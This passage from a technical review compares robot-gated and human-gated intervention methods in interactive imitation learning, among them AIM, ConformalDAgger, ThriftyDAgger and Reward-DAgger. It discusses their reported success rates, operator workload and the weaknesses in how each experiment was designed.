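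*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) introduces the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), which learns to predict when a person would object. AIM trains a score that is −1 for actions the expert took and +1 for the policy's own action in the same state, if the two differ by more than a set amount. Temporal-difference learning spreads these scores to earlier steps, so the robot can ask for help before it goes wrong. The robot asks when the score is above the 95th percentile. In the first one or two runs, the expert decides when to take over, which provides the initial data.

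**ConformalDAgger.** Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, place a margin around each predicted action and adjust it whenever the expert acts:

new margin = old margin + (γ / p) · (miss − α)

"Miss" is 1 if the expert's action falls outside the margin and 0 otherwise, α is the acceptable miss rate, p is the chance of seeing an expert action at that step, and γ scales the adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ/p = 0.05, a miss widens the margin by 0.045 and a hit narrows it by 0.005, so the margin is stable when one action in ten misses. The robot asks for help when the margin becomes too wide.

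The gate in *Reward-DAgger* uses only estimated progress, on a scale from 0 to 1. It fires if progress has fallen almost steadily over the last 75 estimates, by at least 0.05, or if it has shown no upward trend over the last 225. Falling progress suggests a dropped object, and flat progress suggests a robot that keeps missing its grasp. Because the gate doesn't depend on the policy, it needs no recalibration after the policy is retrained.

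### ThriftyDAgger and an expert supervisor

Hoque and colleagues used ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger to train policies on three tasks, with an expert human supervisor providing the corrections. They matched the total number of time steps across the two methods, but not the number of human actions.

| Task | Success, HG-DAgger | Success, ThriftyDAgger | New human actions, HG-DAgger | New human actions, ThriftyDAgger |
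|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a ring on a peg (simulated) | 57 of 100 | 73 of 100 | 1,705 | 4,153 |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 56 of 100 | 52 of 100 | 2,858 | 4,196 |
| Routing a cable (real robot) | 10 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 301 | 347 |

Hoque and colleagues conclude from the peg task that their gate's interventions are as informative as those an expert would choose. But ThriftyDAgger's policy learned from 2.4 times as many new human actions as the human-gated policy, which could explain its lead even if its takeovers were no better timed. On block stacking, it learned from 47% more new actions and did slightly worse.

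The supervisor was clearly better than ThriftyDAgger at preventing failures during training. Across the three tasks, one of 228 human-gated episodes failed, compared with 21 of 227 under ThriftyDAgger. The supervisor, an attentive expert watching one robot, also controlled it less than under ThriftyDAgger.

### One person supervising three robots

The same researchers also tested the gates with 10 participants, some of whom knew nothing about robotics. Each participant supervised three simulated robots for 350 time steps per method. With the robot-gated methods, participants played a card-matching game until a chime signaled them to help. With HG-DAgger, they watched video of all three robots instead of playing the game.

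| Measure | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the robots completed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Interventions | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Human actions | 198 | 234 | 220 | 179 |
| Time spent controlling a robot | 533 s | 448 s | 415 s | 365 s |
| Length of session | 793 s | 613 s | 610 s | 626 s |
| Card pairs found | – | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |

HG-DAgger required participants' attention for the whole 793 seconds, while ThriftyDAgger needed them at the controls for 365. Part of this gap arose because the computer had to draw three video feeds during HG-DAgger sessions, which made them run longer. Participants rated HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger as more mentally demanding and frustrating than the other two methods. SafeDAgger did not require them to monitor the robots, but it interrupted them 22 times, often in situations similar to the one they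 had just handled.

ThriftyDAgger's robots completed 80% more tasks than HG-DAgger's, with slightly fewer human actions. This is good evidence for automatic requests when one person supervises several robots. It is weaker evidence about the usual arrangement of one operator per robot, in which the expert had prevented nearly every failure. The gates also differed in ways besides the timing of takeovers. A robot that had requested help waited for it, while a robot in trouble under HG-DAgger kept moving until somebody noticed. In the robot-gated sessions, the software also decided when to hand control back to the robot. No policy was retrained on the participants' corrections, so the study doesn't show which gate collected better training data.

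### AIM's reported 40% improvement

Cai and colleagues report that AIM improves on ThriftyDAgger by 40% in takeover cost and learning efficiency. Their main test used a driving simulator and limited each method to 2,000 steps of expert involvement.

| Method | Expert actions | All steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 900 | 2,000 | 61% |
| PVP (human-gated) | 400 | 2,000 | 62% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 2,000 | 3,600 | 60% |
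| ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% |
| AIM | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% |

With about the same number of expert actions, AIM's success rate was 41% higher in relative terms than ThriftyDAgger's. In a simulated maze, AIM reached 63% success with 400 expert actions, while ThriftyDAgger reached 42% with 2,000.

The comparison with human gating depends on how the researchers count human involvement. Under HG-DAgger and PVP, every step counts toward the limit on involvement because someone has to watch it. Under the robot-gated methods, only steps with an expert action count. This is a reasonable way to account for monitoring, but it ignores the burden of being on call, and the card-game scores suggest that interruptions are a burden too. Counting only expert actions for both methods favors HG-DAgger in the driving test, where it did slightly better than ThriftyDAgger with fewer than half as many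 expert actions.

The "human" in these experiments was a neural network trained to drive, and it followed a fixed rule, taking over whenever its action differed enough from the policy's. AIM learns to predict exactly this rule, which gives it an advantage it might not have with people. The operators studied by Teegavarapu and colleagues seemed to respond more to lost progress than to the robot's current action.

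Cai and colleagues also trained new policies from scratch on equal numbers of corrections from each method. The corrections AIM requested worked about as well as those PVP collected when the scripted expert chose to take over. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of takeover timing.

### Who the "human" is in other comparisons

Scripted operators are common in this research. In the ConformalDAgger experiments, "human" interventions happened at random in 20% of steps. Even on the real arm, the software chose when to intervene, and a person then supplied the movements. Real operators take over mainly when something looks wrong, so the steps they label would contain more misses than the rest. If the software still assumed a constant intervention probability p, the margin would grow too wide and the robot would request help too often.

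In their TimelyDAgger timing study, Zhao and colleagues likewise fixed the takeover steps in advance. In studies where a person chose when to take over, that person was often a single expert or one of the researchers, as in Chernova and Veloso's highway game. Neither a program nor a researcher is a good guide to how well a newly hired operator would time takeovers. A program can react instantly and never gets bored, but it can't anticipate a problem that its rule doesn't cover, and a researcher at the controls knows what the algorithm needs.

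Recruiting ordinary users is feasible. Smith and colleagues had 14 people with almost no experience of robot arms use HG-DAgger, but compared it with blended control rather than an automatic gate. The AutoIntervene experiments compared an automatic gate with a real operator, but didn't isolate the effect of how takeovers were chosen.

### Reward-DAgger's trials on a real robot

*Reward-DAgger* compares three automatic gates on real robots, with people providing corrections by teleoperation. People supplied the same number of actions per round under each gate and, after each takeover, kept control until the episode ended. These controls make the trials a fairer test of timing than the experiments above, but the trials have no human-gated condition. The table shows success in 20 trials per task, before training and after two rounds.

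| Task | Original policy | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Putting a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Moving bread to a bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Emptying a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Average | 48.8% | 63.8% | 52.5% | 55.0% |

Reward-DAgger's lead over Diff-DAgger amounts to seven successes in 80 trials, so it is promising but uncertain.

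The researchers also wanted to know whether each gate fired in time. An annotator judged whether a person could still have rescued the robot from the state in which the gate fired. A rollout counted as a success if the policy finished alone or if the gate fired while a rescue was still possible. The score then penalises frequent requests:

Score = share of successful rollouts / (1 + share of rollouts in which the gate fired)

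A gate that fired at the start of every rollout would score 0.5, assuming a person can always do the task. With the original policies, which were the same for every method, Reward-DAgger averaged 0.60 and each of the others averaged 0.55. A perfect gate, firing only in rollouts that would otherwise fail and always in time, would have averaged 0.68.

The score combines late requests with unnecessary ones, so a low score doesn't show which error caused it. On the basket task, Reward-DAgger initially scored 0.588. With 20 rollouts, this is possible only if all 20 counted as successes and the gate fired in 14 of them. The original policy completed 15 of 20 without help, so if both figures describe the same rollouts, the gate fired in at least nine that would have succeeded anyway. A gate that never fired would have scored 0.75. Such false alarms were evidently not rare on this task, which was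 unlike those in the progress model's training data, although *Reward-DAgger* describes them as rare.

### What automatic gates miss and what people miss

An ensemble can't detect an error that all its networks make. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues demonstrated this with a robot arm that had learned to wipe a whiteboard in a straight line before the expert switched to a zigzag. Under the EnsembleDAgger baseline, the robot requested little extra help because the networks' predictions still agreed on the straight line. Under ConformalDAgger, it requested much more. In a simulated version of the problem, expert involvement rose from about 20% of steps to 60% under ConformalDAgger when the expert's goal changed, but stayed near 30% under EnsembleDAgger. The methods performed similarly when the expert didn't change. ConformalDAgger adjusts its margin only when the expert acts, so without expert input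 the robot can't detect that its behaviour is out of date.

An ensemble can also miss sudden hazards. In one drive that Cai and colleagues examined, the car in front turned sharply and the expert judged that help was necessary, but the ensemble's disagreement did not trigger a warning. At another point, it triggered a request for help on a curve that the policy could handle. Adding a risk measure prevents some of these errors. On the peg task, removing either the risk measure or the novelty measure from ThriftyDAgger lowered its success rate from 73% to 49%, so each measure caught problems that the other missed. But a risk estimate learned from past attempts is unreliable in situations unlike any of them.

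Progress estimates don't depend on the policy's confidence, but they detect a problem only after it has begun. A robot may repeat a failed grasp for several seconds before Reward-DAgger's gate fires. *Reward-DAgger* acknowledges that this delay makes the method less suitable for dangerous tasks. A person can sometimes see a collision coming before any progress is lost.

People are weaker at noticing slow or undramatic problems. Most participants in the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues missed a wrong turn. A simple alert triggered when the explored area hadn't grown for 10 seconds would probably have caught it. Vigilance research also shows that people's attention fades during long, uneventful sessions, while software applies the same checks throughout.

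### Letting either side trigger a takeover

Because people and software miss different failures, it makes sense to let either start a takeover. Suppose an operator misses 20% of failures and an automatic gate misses 30%. Only 6% of failures escape both if their misses are independent, but 20% do if the gate misses every failure that the operator misses. The robot is also interrupted by false alarms from both.

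Human and automatic takeover decisions can be combined by having the software raise an alert and letting the person decide what to do. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) tested this with 20 participants, mostly novices, who supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored outdoors. Participants helped the robot by placing waypoints on a map, while also checking the labels on objects it had detected. Each person did three 10-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with alerts from fixed rules about lack of movement or progress, and one with alerts from a learned model. The learned model tended to raise an alert when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and a person's help was likely to work.

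| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Learned alerts increased the explored area by 19% and lowered workload by nearly a quarter compared with no alerts. Participants said alerts helped most when they were busy with the object labels. The study did not retrain the robot, so it measures how much alerts help a distracted supervisor, not how good the corrections are as training data.

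Most participants in the earlier tunnel study, especially novices, said they would prefer the robot to ask for help. More experienced participants were more inclined to step in without being asked. An interface that allows both would suit either group.

Software can also provide the correction itself, with a person present as a backup. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) did this in *UniIntervene++* while training a real arm by reinforcement learning on five tasks. Their system switches between the policy, a controller that steers back to a recorded demonstration, and a programmed plan that can, for example, reopen the gripper and retry a grasp. It also lets the policy run unassisted at regular intervals to check how much the policy has improved.

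When an operator chose the takeovers and made the corrections, the final policies succeeded 83.7% of the time, and the operator controlled the robot for 54% of training steps. With the automatic system, the policies succeeded 89.7% of the time, and a human controlled the robot for 0.8% of steps. The robot still received help in 56% of steps, but software provided nearly all of it.

The timing and kind of help seem to have mattered. When Lin and colleagues replaced the learned choices with random ones, success fell from 88% to 75% at moving a ring and from 85% to 80% at folding a towel. The 0.8% figure counts only the steps in which a person controlled the robot. Someone still had to be ready to override the robot, particularly early in training, when the policy sometimes reached unsafe states. Lin and colleagues didn't measure how closely that person had to watch.
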